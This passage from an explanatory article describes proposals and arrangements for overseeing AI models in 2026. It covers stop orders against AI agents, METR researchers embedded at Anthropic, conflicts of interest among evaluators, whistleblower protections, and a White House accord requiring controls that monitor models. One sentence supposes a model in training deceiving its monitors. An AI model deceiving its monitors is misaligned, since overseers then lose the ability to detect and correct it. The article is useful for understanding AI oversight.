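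Perez also thinks regulators should give the orders and companies should operate the controls, but he would extend the duty to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. He would also set requirements for orders, most of which the June directive would have failed: each order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state what must happen before the system could restart, and lapse after a short time unless the agency showed a fresh need for it.

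His plan would need many companies to act together, possibly in several countries. After the Conficker worm began infecting computers worldwide in November 2008, security firms, internet registries and others formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A law could compel the companies within one country, but an agent might be using servers in another. Perez also warns that letting more people issue stop orders creates more opportunities to forge them, so every company would have to check who sent each order.

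### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside experts work inside them, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October it announced that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that their access is comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model design.

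METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, other evaluators such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

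Neither account of the terms includes a power to stop anything. If METR found that a model in training was deceiving its monitors, it could tell Anthropic's staff and then the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop the training. Most outside overseers can do less. The Commonwealth Ombudsman misjudged Robodebt partly because officials chose which documents to send. Evaluators with their own access to internal tools are harder to mislead in that way.

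Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says large banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

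Money may also affect how freely an evaluator speaks. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody with other significant business at a lab should assess it. Anthropic has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would avoid that conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will support.

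OpenAI was still completing its contracts with outside assessors in October. Two of the three safety researchers it had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI denied this. If other employees believe the researchers anyway, they may tell the assessors less.

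State law offers such employees limited protection. Perez reports that California and Connecticut forbid AI developers from punishing safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients. Connecticut will also approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models in a trial that starts in 2027, but developers may decline to take part.

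### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits each company to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking into other systems
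- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Under the accord, the outside auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The accord does not specify what the auditor may see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least for now, agree with it on what to test.

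Perez points out that the accord does not mention halting a model. Laws and lenders require companies to have approved accounts, so a financial auditor who refuses approval can cause a company serious trouble, but no American law requires an AI company to have a favourable safety audit before it releases or keeps running a model. The board committees also have no stated power to block a release, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose approval right comes from a separate agreement.

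The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by that January date. If the auditor reports that a control has failed, the committee is supposed to make sure the company repairs it, but the company can keep the model running during the repair.
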